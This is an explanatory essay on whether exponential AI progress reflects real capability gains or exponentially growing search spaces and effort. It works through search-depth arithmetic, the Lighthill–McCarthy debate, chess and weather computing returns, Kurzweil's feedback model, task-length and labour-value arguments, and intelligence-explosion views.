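# Is exponential progress in AI real, or an effect of exponentially growing search spaces?

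## Search problems, effort and capability

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, such as doubling every two years. People often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) this way, but they measure different quantities, such as the computing that goes into a system, the money it costs, its scores on tests, or the length of the tasks it can finish. Critics reply that some of these quantities could grow exponentially while the systems themselves improve only steadily. They draw on the study of search in computer science. In many search problems, each further step of difficulty multiplies the number of possibilities, so a machine has to do many times more work to get slightly further.

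The dispute therefore requires a distinction between effort and capability. Effort is the computing steps, money or working time that someone puts into solving a problem. Capability is what a system can do, and how to measure it is part of the disagreement.

### A small search problem

A simple puzzle starts from the number 1 and allows two kinds of step, doubling the number or adding 3. The goal is to reach 28. There are two possible sequences of one step, four of two steps, eight of three steps and sixteen of four steps. Only one of those sixteen works (add, add, double, double, which gives 1, 4, 7, 14, 28), and no shorter sequence does. A program that uses no knowledge of the puzzle's structure can try every sequence in order of length and find the answer in at most 30 attempts.

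The search space of a problem is the set of all candidate solutions or sequences of steps that the problem allows. The branching factor, b, is the average number of choices at each step (here, 2), and the depth, d, is the number of steps. Each additional step extends every existing sequence in b ways, so d steps give b × b × … × b, or b^d, sequences. This count is approximate for most real problems because the number of choices varies from one position to the next.

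A program that searches level by level also examines the positions at shallower levels. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives the total, including the starting position, as (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1). Most of these positions are at the last level. With b = 10, all the earlier levels together add only about 11% to the last level's b^d positions, which is why b^d alone is the usual estimate of the work.

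Chess is the standard example. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) simplify it to 10 available moves per turn. Looking four moves ahead (counting each side's move separately) then requires 10,000 evaluations, and looking six ahead requires 1,000,000, a hundred times as many. In real chess, a typical position has about 35 legal moves. For a game of 80 moves, counted the same way, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar calculate roughly 10^123 sequences, far more than any computer could examine.

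### How deep a given effort reaches

Suppose a program can examine C sequences in the time available. Setting b^d equal to C and solving for d gives the depth it can reach:

d = log C / log b

Doubling the computing power C raises the depth by log 2 / log b, which does not depend on C. The fortieth doubling therefore adds the same depth as the first, although it requires vastly more computing power. Economists and computer scientists call returns logarithmic when each tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the result, and exhaustive search is the clearest example.

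For chess, with b = 35, doubling the computing adds about 0.19 of a move by one side to the search depth. A program needs 35 times the computing, a little over five doublings, to search one move further. In the board game Go, where a player has around 250 options per turn, a doubling adds about 0.13 of a move.

The same formula implies that search depth grows linearly when computing, C, grows exponentially. If C grows by a factor of g every year, depth increases by a constant amount, log g / log b, every year.

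All this assumes that the program examines every possibility, but better methods skip many of them. A chess program that uses alpha–beta pruning stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already checked. In the ideal case, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar note, this cuts the work from b^d to b^(d/2), as though the branching factor had shrunk to its square root. For chess that means an effective b of about 5.9, so doubling the computing adds about 0.39 of a move instead of 0.19.

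A faster machine adds to the search depth, while a method that cuts b to its square root doubles the depth reachable with the same amount of computing. Even ideal pruning leaves more than 10^61 sequences in a full game of chess, so the problem stays exponential with a smaller base.

A good method can therefore need much less effort than the size of the search space suggests. In the number puzzle, for example, a solver can work backwards from 28, halving or subtracting 3. An odd number can't be the result of doubling, so the only option is to subtract 3. At the fourth step, the backward search has six sequences, while the forward search has sixteen. Half of the numbers along the way are even, so the average branching factor falls from 2 to about 1.5. Over twenty steps, that reduces the number of sequences from about a million to about 3,300.

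Some problems can be solved without exponential effort even though their search spaces grow exponentially. A shuffled pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, yet a careful person can sort it with fewer than 300 comparisons, because each comparison rules out a large share of the orders at once. For a large family of scheduling, packing and logic problems, however, nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in effort in the worst case. Better methods can also involve trade-offs. Thompson and colleagues point out that a chess program with a smarter evaluation considers fewer moves at each point but uses more computing on each position, so programmers have to balance the two.

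### An invented solver and two senses of "artefact"

To illustrate the dispute, suppose a program has one hour to solve each puzzle, and it solves puzzles with a branching factor of 10 by exhaustive search. Its method never changes, but its speed rises tenfold every five years, doubling about every 18 months. In its first year, it can examine a million positions in an hour, which is enough to solve six-step puzzles. Suppose also that people need one minute for a six-step puzzle, and that each additional step multiplies that time by ten.

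| Year | Positions examined in an hour | Depth reached | Time people need for the hardest puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 6 steps | 1 minute |
| 5 | 10 million | 7 steps | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 100 million | 8 steps | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 15 | 1 billion | 9 steps | about 17 hours |
| 20 | 10 billion | 10 steps | about 167 hours |

Over twenty years, the number of positions grows by a factor of 10,000, while the search depth rises from 6 to 10. The time a human needs for the hardest puzzle the program can solve also grows by a factor of 10,000, from one minute to about four working weeks. The same program's progress is therefore exponential when measured by positions or human time, but linear when measured by depth.

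A critic who calls exponential progress an "artefact" could be making two different objections, one to each of the exponential columns. The first is that only the effort grows exponentially. On this view, the number of positions examined measures effort, and it is a mistake to present its growth as growth in ability. Running the latest program on the old hardware shows how much of the gain came from the method. The hypothetical solver reaches six steps again on its first machine, so none of its gain did.

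The other objection is that the growth is exponential only because of how the unit, human time, increases with difficulty. The complaint about effort doesn't apply directly here, because human time measures a result, and the program really does solve the 167-hour puzzle. But the factor of 10 per step was an assumption about people. If each further step only doubled the time people needed, the same solver would go from one minute to 16 minutes in twenty years, doubling every five years instead of every 18 months. If each step added a flat ten minutes, human time for the same solver would rise in a straight line, to 41 minutes.

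In the version in the table, the two exponential columns are the same curve. Each step multiplies the time people need by the branching factor, just as it does for the machine, so every minute of human time corresponds to a million positions. Measuring the solver in human time is therefore the same as measuring its computing in different units.

The last column is still valid. A firm that would otherwise pay somebody for 167 hours saves 167 hours, and a step from nine to ten is worth far more to it than a step from six to seven. The column misleads only when a reader takes it as a measure of how much further ahead the solver can search, where each step counts the same.

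### Combinatorial explosion, Moore's law and the intelligence explosion

The worry about search is about as old as AI research, but its best-known statement came from an outsider, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to survey the field and published the result in 1973. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) singled out the failure to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. He defined the term for a store of knowledge rather than a game, as the explosive growth in the number of ways to group the store's items, according to given rules, as the store gets larger. The arithmetic resembles that of the search tree. If any group of facts might matter to a question, n facts form 2^n groups, and every new fact doubles the count.

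Lighthill wrote that the explosion had disappointed hopes for automatic theorem proving by "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Taken literally, this goes too far, because under the depth formula a given speedup always adds a fixed amount of search depth. But that amount is small when the branching factor is large. At b = 1,000, a machine ten times as fast searches a third of a step deeper.

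He cited chess as support. After about 25 years of work, chess programs had reached "experienced amateur" standard, and he credited even that success mainly to human skill in writing the rules they used to score positions. He called this use of stored human knowledge "heuristic" and considered the dependence on it a serious setback for the more ambitious claims of AI.

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, disputed this reading in his reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that a heuristic, in the usual sense, is a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. Against Lighthill, he cited experience with chess programs, which usually went wrong because they had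 failed to examine a line of play and less often because they had misjudged the position at the end of one, so choosing which lines to examine mattered more than scoring positions.

McCarthy had the stronger argument on the narrow point, because the size of the space determines the amount of computation only for a method that ignores the structure of the problem. Lighthill also doubted whether anyone would find good enough methods for broad problems, and counting sequences could not settle that question. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar link the report to the first "AI winter", the fall in funding and confidence of the mid-1970s. They argue that formal barriers of this kind contributed to the fragility of the leading approaches, alongside economics, hardware and the habits of research communities, but they don't claim that the mathematics alone caused the winter.

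Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year; in 1975 he changed the period to two years. This trend is called Moore's law, a name also used loosely for the growth in computing per dollar that came with it. It let search programs do exponentially more computation for roughly the same price. If computing doubles every two years, an exhaustive chess program can look about a tenth of a move further ahead each year with no new ideas. More generally, Thompson and colleagues point out that exponential growth in an input can offset its diminishing returns and keep results improving at a steady pace. Once computing stops getting cheaper, however, each further step multiplies the cost.

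The same year, 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described a much more dramatic kind of growth in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

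Good's argument leaves open how hard each improvement is to find, which is what the search formula describes. He did think it "fairly probable" that, if somebody could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Under exhaustive search with b = 10, double the money buys 0.3 of a step. Designing minds may be nothing like exhaustive search, but the difference shows how much progress depends on the returns to effort.

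An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation in capability caused by AI systems that improve AI systems. The term doesn't specify a growth curve. Growth could be exponential, in which case capability is finite at every date, however fast it grows. It could also follow a model with a finite-time singularity, meaning that the model's equations reach infinity at a definite date. For example, if the first doubling of some quantity takes five years, the next takes two and a half, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. No physical quantity can do this, so the model must stop being true by the date of the singularity.

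Three positions on AI progress start from this material. The first is that exponential effort produces only steady gains, as Thompson and colleagues report for chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. The second is that capability grows exponentially, because the tasks a system can do grow by a constant factor in length or value, and the extra effort is simply what that growth requires. The third is that the shape of the curve depends on the scale, since the same record can be a straight line when measured in steps and an exponential when measured in hours, so anyone who picks a scale should justify the choice.

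## The case that exponential effort buys only steady gains

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote a series of posts on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), arguing against the "Singularity", the idea that the growth of machine intelligence will at some point become explosive. In the second post, *Why Self-Improvement Isn't Enough*, he noted that computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement, without making anyone ten billion times happier. People want computing for what it does for them, and Felten argued that attempts to turn it into things they care about, such as health, seem to meet sharply diminishing returns.

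Felten's numerical example was chess. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a given gap between two ratings always implies the same expected score. A player rated 100 points above another can expect to score 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. Felten graphed the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s to the time of writing, and the result was close to a straight line. Hardware improved exponentially over the same 30-odd years, and he wrote that the algorithms did too. Exponential improvement in the inputs had produced what he called "merely linear improvement in the natural measure of output".

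Felten counts better algorithms among the inputs, so his claim is broader than the depth formula, which accounts only for faster machines. His claim also depends on the scale being "natural", because measuring the same games on a different scale would turn the straight line into a curve. He returned to the choice of scale in his next post.

The ratings look solid. AI Impacts, a research group, examined the Swedish chess computer association's rating list, which is based on thousands of games played on standard hardware at tournament time limits. The group assumed a linear trend and looked for sudden jumps. It found none equal to ten years of ordinary progress, and only a minor one, equal to four years, in 2008. The analysis did not independently test whether the trend was linear, but it would have revealed large jumps.

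Felten then turned to Good's intelligence explosion. If designing better machines is like chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its skill as a designer, and no explosion follows. He estimated that machine intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly. He admitted that nobody can know whether machine design is like this, though he found it "very plausible". He concluded that people who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design is different from chess.

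### Performance and computing in five fields

Felten's graph plots ratings against time, so it doesn't show how much computing power each rating took. Thompson and colleagues collected that information for chess and four other fields. In each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the gain in performance associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

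| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Average error of temperature forecasts three days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
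| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The "share of variation explained" measures how closely the data points follow the line, and would be 100% if every program's rating lay exactly on it. For forecasts seven days ahead, it falls to 73%.

The chess data run from a program of 1957 to one of 2019. Up to 2006 the ratings come from matches against people, and after that from matches between programs, because people could no longer keep up. Thompson and colleagues measured computing as the number of positions a program examines per second, and the fitted line is

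Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

A program that examines a thousand positions a second should therefore have a rating of about 1,800. The rating should be about 2,530 at a million positions a second and about 3,260 at a billion. A program with ten times the computing power has an expected score of about 80% against the same program without it.

The computing power used by chess programs grew by an average of 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a log scale (10^0.14 ≈ 1.38). At the line's 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, that growth would add 34 points a year. The programs gained 37.6 points a year, so on this estimate growth in computing would account for nearly all of the trend. The same calculation for Go gives 71 points a year against an observed 84, although the observed figure goes back to the 1970s and the computing data only to 1990.

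IBM's engineers had estimated a similar slope in advance. When they planned the hardware for Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, they expected a gain of 200 Elo points for every tenfold increase in speed. Their estimate is good support for the chess result because they had to choose a machine based on it.

The weather figures pass the same kind of check. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) cut the average error of its temperature forecasts three days ahead from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Its computing power grew by about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, or 8.1 over the 45 years. If each order of magnitude cuts the error by a third of a degree, the error should have fallen by 2.7 °F, and it actually fell by 2.8 °F.

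The other two fields provide much weaker evidence. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from a regular prediction contest and found usable computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its recorded success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100%. The remaining company, BP, increased its computing power about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, this would have raised its success rate by 228 points, but a success rate can't rise by more than 100. The regression offsets this gain with an estimate that drilling became harder as companies used up the easy sites, which lowered the success rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the period. Two such large, offsetting estimates give little indication of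 how much BP would gain from its next computer.

### What the game tree accounts for

Exponential search spaces partly explain these results in chess. With ideal pruning, ten times the computing adds about 1.3 moves by one side to the search depth. But the depth formula doesn't determine how much playing strength an extra move of depth adds. For the ratings to rise in a straight line, each extra move has to add about the same amount, roughly 190 Elo points if depth is the only source of gain. People found that this is approximately true by playing games, since the mathematics of the tree doesn't require it.

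Under exhaustive search, ten times the computing lets a program look 0.65 of a move further ahead in chess but only about 0.4 of a move further in Go. If an extra move of depth added the same strength in both games, Go programs should gain about two-thirds as many points as chess programs. They gain slightly more, so either an extra move adds more strength in Go, or the programs got stronger in some way other than looking further along every line.

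Weather forecasting has no game tree. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how they affect one another. Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing, so the computing required grows with the cube of the resolution, which is much slower than exponential growth. Ten times the computing still shrinks the width of a block by a factor of about 2.2, as it did in 1980. The European weather centre went from blocks 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km wide in 2016.

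So resolution can improve exponentially along with computing. The diminishing returns come in turning a finer grid into a better forecast. Small errors in the starting measurements grow as the model runs forward, so forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the computing by 50 or 100.

In oil exploration, computers reconstruct underground rock from the way sound waves travel through it. Until the early 1980s, they could handle only two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional models then became affordable, and Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70% for wells drilled with them and 30–35% for wells drilled without them. This looks more like a single large step than a steady return on each tenfold increase in computing power.

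The five fields therefore show similar lines for different reasons. This supports the general claim that effort has diminishing returns, since that claim doesn't require every problem to be a tree search. But it weakens the more specific claim that growing search spaces explain the pattern, because they explain only part of it in chess and none of it in weather forecasting or drilling.

### Whether the computing caused the gains

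Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same decades will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. A standard precaution is to check whether performance rose most when computing rose most. Thompson and colleagues ran this test in an appendix, and the results are weaker. In chess, the gain per tenfold increase in computing falls from 242 Elo points to 93, and changes in computing explain only 3% of the changes in rating. The gain in Go remains large, at 209 points. In weather forecasting, the effect remains clear three days ahead but not at longer ranges. They point out that the test is hard to pass because it requires an immediate effect, and programmers may need time to exploit new hardware.

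Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading mainly with experiments that people in these fields already run, rather than with statistics. If NOAA wants to know whether a computer twice as fast would improve its forecasts, it can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two. It then uses the results to argue for funding the new machine. Their other argument is that owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on more computing, when they could have used falling prices to cut their costs. They concede that this way of establishing a cause is unorthodox in economics, and that chess after 1997 fits it less well because spending on chess machines fell.

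This defence shows that more computing helps, but not how much, since an owner will buy a bigger machine for any gain worth more than its price. Measuring the return to computing alone requires holding the method fixed, as in an experiment at the end of the same paper. The group behind Rosetta@home, which uses volunteers' idle computers to predict protein structures, ran its existing method with increasing amounts of computing. For the hardest class of proteins, the text reports a 3% improvement per tenfold increase, while the accompanying regression suggests only 0.3 of a point out of 100. Both figures are well below the 6.7 points in the main result, which compares different systems. Much of that 6.7 must come from better methods that arrived along with the bigger computers.

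Thompson and colleagues allow for this when they credit the gains to computing and "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". The two are hard to separate in chess as well, where *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* puts computing's share of recent progress at 30–50%. Felten's version of the argument still holds, because he counted algorithms as an input from the start. But the slope of 242 points then can't be used to predict what a programmer would gain by buying ten times the hardware and changing nothing else.

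A slope measured for past methods also need not hold for new ones. Go programs of the 1990s relied heavily on hand-written knowledge, and many gained little from faster machines. From 2006, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing out many sample games from it, let programs gain more strength from extra computing than those earlier programs had.

The shape of the curve is also in doubt. If the straight line for weather continued, nine more tenfold increases in computing would reduce the three-day error to zero, which no forecaster expects. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, the form that economists usually assume, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error by a fixed percentage, here about 8%. It explains 92% of the variation, against 94% for the straight line. Under the power law, exponential growth in computing makes the error shrink exponentially too,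 at about 1.5% a year. Over the 45 years on record, the two curves almost coincide. So although the data are good evidence that enormous growth in computing went with modest gains, they leave it unclear whether those gains were linear or slowly exponential.

### From five fields to a general rule

The philosopher David Thorstad generalized these findings in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), writing that on almost any measure, exponential growth in computer capacity has led "at best to linear growth in performance". The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He argued that anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period. He answered the objection that chess ratings and forecast errors are poor measures of intelligence by saying that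 his opponents should supply better measures that do grow exponentially, and that he knew of no plausible one at the time.

Five fields are a small sample for a claim about "almost any measure", and three of them could never have met his challenge because they use bounded scales, on which nothing can grow exponentially for long. A success rate and a structure score can't exceed 100, and a forecast error can't fall below zero.

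Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses a more recent example, a chart of one AI model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for elite high school students. Accuracy rises in a straight line against a logarithmic scale of computing, both for training the model and for running it on the problems, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the computing needed. This is a real cost to whoever pays for the computing, but the same caution applies, because accuracy stops at 100% and can't show what happens to ability beyond the test.

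The boldest version of the claim is that, as a law of nature, every doubling of resources brings the same increase in capability. A programmer can do noticeably more in two days than in one, but not noticeably more in 366 days than in 365. Animal brains are meant to show the same pattern, with hundreds of neurons in worms, many thousands in insects and millions or billions in mammals. The human brain is hard to reconcile with this law, because it only tripled in size over the last five or six million years, about one and a half doublings, while human abilities grew far out of proportion. A defender can reply that apes were already highly developed and lacked one component, symbolic thought, which unlocked everything else once it was added. That may be true, but it means that a small input can have a very large effect when it supplies a missing part. There is also no way to check that the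 increases are equal without a unit of capability that works for both worms and programmers.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, applied the idea to science in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He noted that the number of scientists grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century, yet in his judgement physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He explained this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each picks the set of remaining discoveries with the highest total impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet read this as an exponential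 decline, which would mean that a field needs exponentially growing effort to keep progress linear.

His numbers don't support that reading. In an exponential decline, each value is the same fraction of the one before, but here the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. If researchers start with the discoveries that have the most impact per point of effort, the expected total after k researchers is about 816 × √k for roughly the first 16 of them. That formula gives 816, 338 and 259 for the first three researchers, close to his results. Under a square-root law, four times the effort doubles the total impact, so exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing impact, at a slower rate, until good discoveries run short. The simulation shows how a finite field runs out of good discoveries. The claim that progress is linear rests on Chollet's impression of the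 history of science, and he told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog" that still needed data.

The economist John Quiggin had a similar idea earlier, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), which considered how Moore's law would affect economic growth. If people buy more than twice as much computing when its price halves, computing takes a growing share of the economy and pulls overall growth up towards its own pace. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks. Steady growth needs a balance between the two, which seems an unlikely coincidence. Quiggin suggested that the balance might not be a coincidence if most problems eventually resemble weather forecasting, "where linear improvements in performance require exponential growth in computation", but said he still had to work this through.

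The algebra is short. Let C be the amount of computing a buyer uses, p its price per unit, and a × ln C the value of the results, so that each tenfold increase adds the same value. The buyer keeps buying until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

a / C = p, and therefore p × C = a

Total spending, p × C, is then the same at every price, so a buyer buys twice as much when the price halves. Logarithmic returns produce Quiggin's balance as long as each step in performance is worth as much money as the one before.

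Actual buyers behaved differently. In all five fields, Thompson and colleagues found long periods in which the total cost of the computing rose by orders of magnitude, even though each unit was getting cheaper. Rivalry may explain some of this, since spending on chess machines peaked with the matches against Kasparov and then fell. Growing budgets may explain more. The later steps may also have been worth more to the buyers than the earlier ones, in which case performance rose in a straight line while its value curved upwards.

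## The case that capability itself grows exponentially

The best-known defender of exponential progress is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that people underestimate future progress because they assume that today's pace of change will continue, when the pace doubles about every ten years. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. Doubling every decade from that pace would produce about 14,800 years of progress over a century, but Kurzweil's figure is higher because he expected the doublings to speed up as well.

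A "year of progress" is a weak unit because it depends on how many major changes of method, or "paradigm shifts", someone counts in each period. A historian with a different list of events could draw a different curve. Kurzweil had firmer data for computing. He worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 bought with each of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his account, that number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

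Kurzweil described Moore's law as the fifth technology to carry the trend, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, and he argued that a new one takes over at that point. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to succeed it.

### Kurzweil's feedback model

Kurzweil's explanation for the trend is that people use each generation of tools to build the next. He put this into a small model, in which V is the computing that a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

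V = a × W

dW/dt = b × V

Kurzweil's model assumes that computing per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge, W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Together, these assumptions make both quantities grow exponentially. Kurzweil then added exponentially growing spending on computers, N, which changes the equation for knowledge growth to dW/dt = b × N × V, where b is a constant. The growth rate now grows exponentially too, which he called "double" exponential growth. Even then, neither quantity becomes infinite in finite time, as it would in a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil used "Singularity" to mean a period of growth too steep for people today to follow.

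The model depends on the second equation. If spending is constant and computing brings only logarithmic returns in research, as Felten would expect, then dW/dt is proportional to log V, and W grows only slightly faster than a straight line. The record of the 49 machines can't settle which version is right, because exponentially growing spending alone could produce exponential growth in W, even if faster computers didn't help design new ones.

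Critics reject the next step, from computing power to intelligence. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per connection). He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He conceded that such hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human abilities. He hoped to get the software mainly by copying the brain's design, using robots the size of blood cells to scan it from inside.

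Yet Kurzweil also predicted that machine intelligence would be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than human intelligence by the end of the century. That number makes sense only if intelligence is proportional to calculations per second, an assumption Thorstad attacked with his transistor counts. Barkley Rosser raised a similar objection in a reader's comment at Econlib (2005). He argued that if research has diminishing returns, twice as many innovations need not bring twice the improvement in productivity, and noted that patents had multiplied for decades while productivity growth changed little. Another reader correctly replied that economic growth of 1% or 3% a year is itself exponential, but Kurzweil had predicted that the growth rate would rise.

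### The value of working time

A more recent argument measures AI progress by the value of the work a system can do, rather than by its intelligence. Employers pay by the hour for much of the work they buy, so a new system that can do two hours of a person's work where the old one did one is worth about twice as much to them, whatever its developer spent to build it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that the length of software tasks these models can complete doubles at regular intervals. If the hours of work AI can do double in the same way, their value should double too.

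This can happen even when technical gains are shrinking. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made up of a chain of steps. A model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n, and the length at which the model succeeds half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

H, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 percentage points, which a test of single steps would barely detect, but it makes H ten times longer.

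Sinha and colleagues also tested how many steps language models can carry out accurately when a task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but without room to reason before answering, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. In a version that put many steps into one turn, a reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

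The real models didn't follow the formula exactly, because those that answered without reasoning made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. The formula also leaves out how much computing it takes to lower the error rate. A task ten times longer needs about a tenth of the error rate, which might take ten times the computing or a thousand times. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that growth in task length has to be proportional to growth in computing, given that both have grown at constant rates since 2019 and that spending on computing also leads to better algorithms.

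The working-time argument is compatible with this, since it is about what the buyer gets. But it requires the cost of running the system to stay below wages. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that when leading models attempt tasks they complete only half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a person would. It adds that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

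Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, combined the two views in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which is close to what Felten says about chess. He also claimed that linear increases in intelligence have "super-exponential" value, and he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop.

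The two claims are compatible. Suppose that each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, and that each unit multiplies value by m. If m is 10, value grows in proportion to resources. If m is 3, value still grows exponentially when resources do, but a hundredfold increase in resources multiplies value by only nine. "Super-exponential" means that m itself keeps rising. Altman gave no measurements of m, and his company stood to benefit if investors believed it was large.

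### Longer tasks and more work

The working-time argument depends on a two-hour task being worth twice as much as a one-hour task. But an employer can also get two hours of work from a system limited to one-hour tasks by giving it two of them. The ability to do longer tasks matters because some jobs can't be divided into short pieces, so its value depends on how much of that work there is at each length.

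In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak guessed that the share of an occupation's tasks that take a person longer than T hours is proportional to 1/T. If he is right, each doubling of the length of task that AI can handle halves the share that still needs people. If that length doubles every six months, an occupation goes from half automated to 97% automated in two years.

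Barak also used a simplified version of a model by the economist B. Jones to show what this would do to output. People still do a share ρ of the tasks, AI does the rest λ times as productively, and the work isn't finished until both are done. Output per worker, compared with no AI, is then

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

If people still do a quarter of the tasks and AI is ten times as productive on the rest, output roughly triples. Infinitely productive AI would only quadruple it. But if the share of tasks left to people, ρ, keeps halving, the ceiling of 1/ρ keeps doubling, so exponential growth in task length could lead to exponential growth in output per worker.

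Barak called his assumption about task lengths "very rough and not really justified". He also noted that the share of automated tasks has risen slowly and roughly linearly over the past 80 years. If some tasks always need a person, ρ can't keep halving. If those tasks make up 10% of the total, output per worker can never rise more than tenfold.

One firm can value an hour of work at the going wage, but a large new supply of labour would lower that wage unless capital such as buildings and machines grew too. Using a standard economic formula with capital held fixed, Barak estimated that doubling the workforce would raise output by about 50%. Repeated doublings would still make output grow exponentially, though more slowly than labour.

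MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, claim that AI's total "cognitive labour" is growing more than 500 times faster than people's. They point out that the computing used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year, that better training methods triple its effectiveness each year, and that improvements made after the main training add another factor of three. They also count the growing stock of computers available to run the models.

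These all measure computing and efficiency. Converting them into labour is reasonable when extra computing runs more copies of a system on separate jobs, since twice as many copies do twice as many jobs. The conversion is much less clearly justified when the extra computing trains a single better model, because the dispute is about how much better that model gets.

Working hours are an imperfect measure of value even for individual tasks. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, uses separate figures for the time junior workers needed to do each task without AI and the task's estimated market price. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of work agents, warns against equating hours or pay with economic return, which also depends on whether professionals accept the result and how much human checking it needs.

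### The narrow human range

Progress could also have abrupt effects without any acceleration in capability, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He draws a long scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and the two humans close together. People tend to imagine a much shorter scale with those two humans at opposite ends, but Yudkowsky argues that both have the same brain structures and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was cleverer.

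A machine that moves along this line at a steady speed spends a long time below the human range and very little inside it. In an example from Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, an AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

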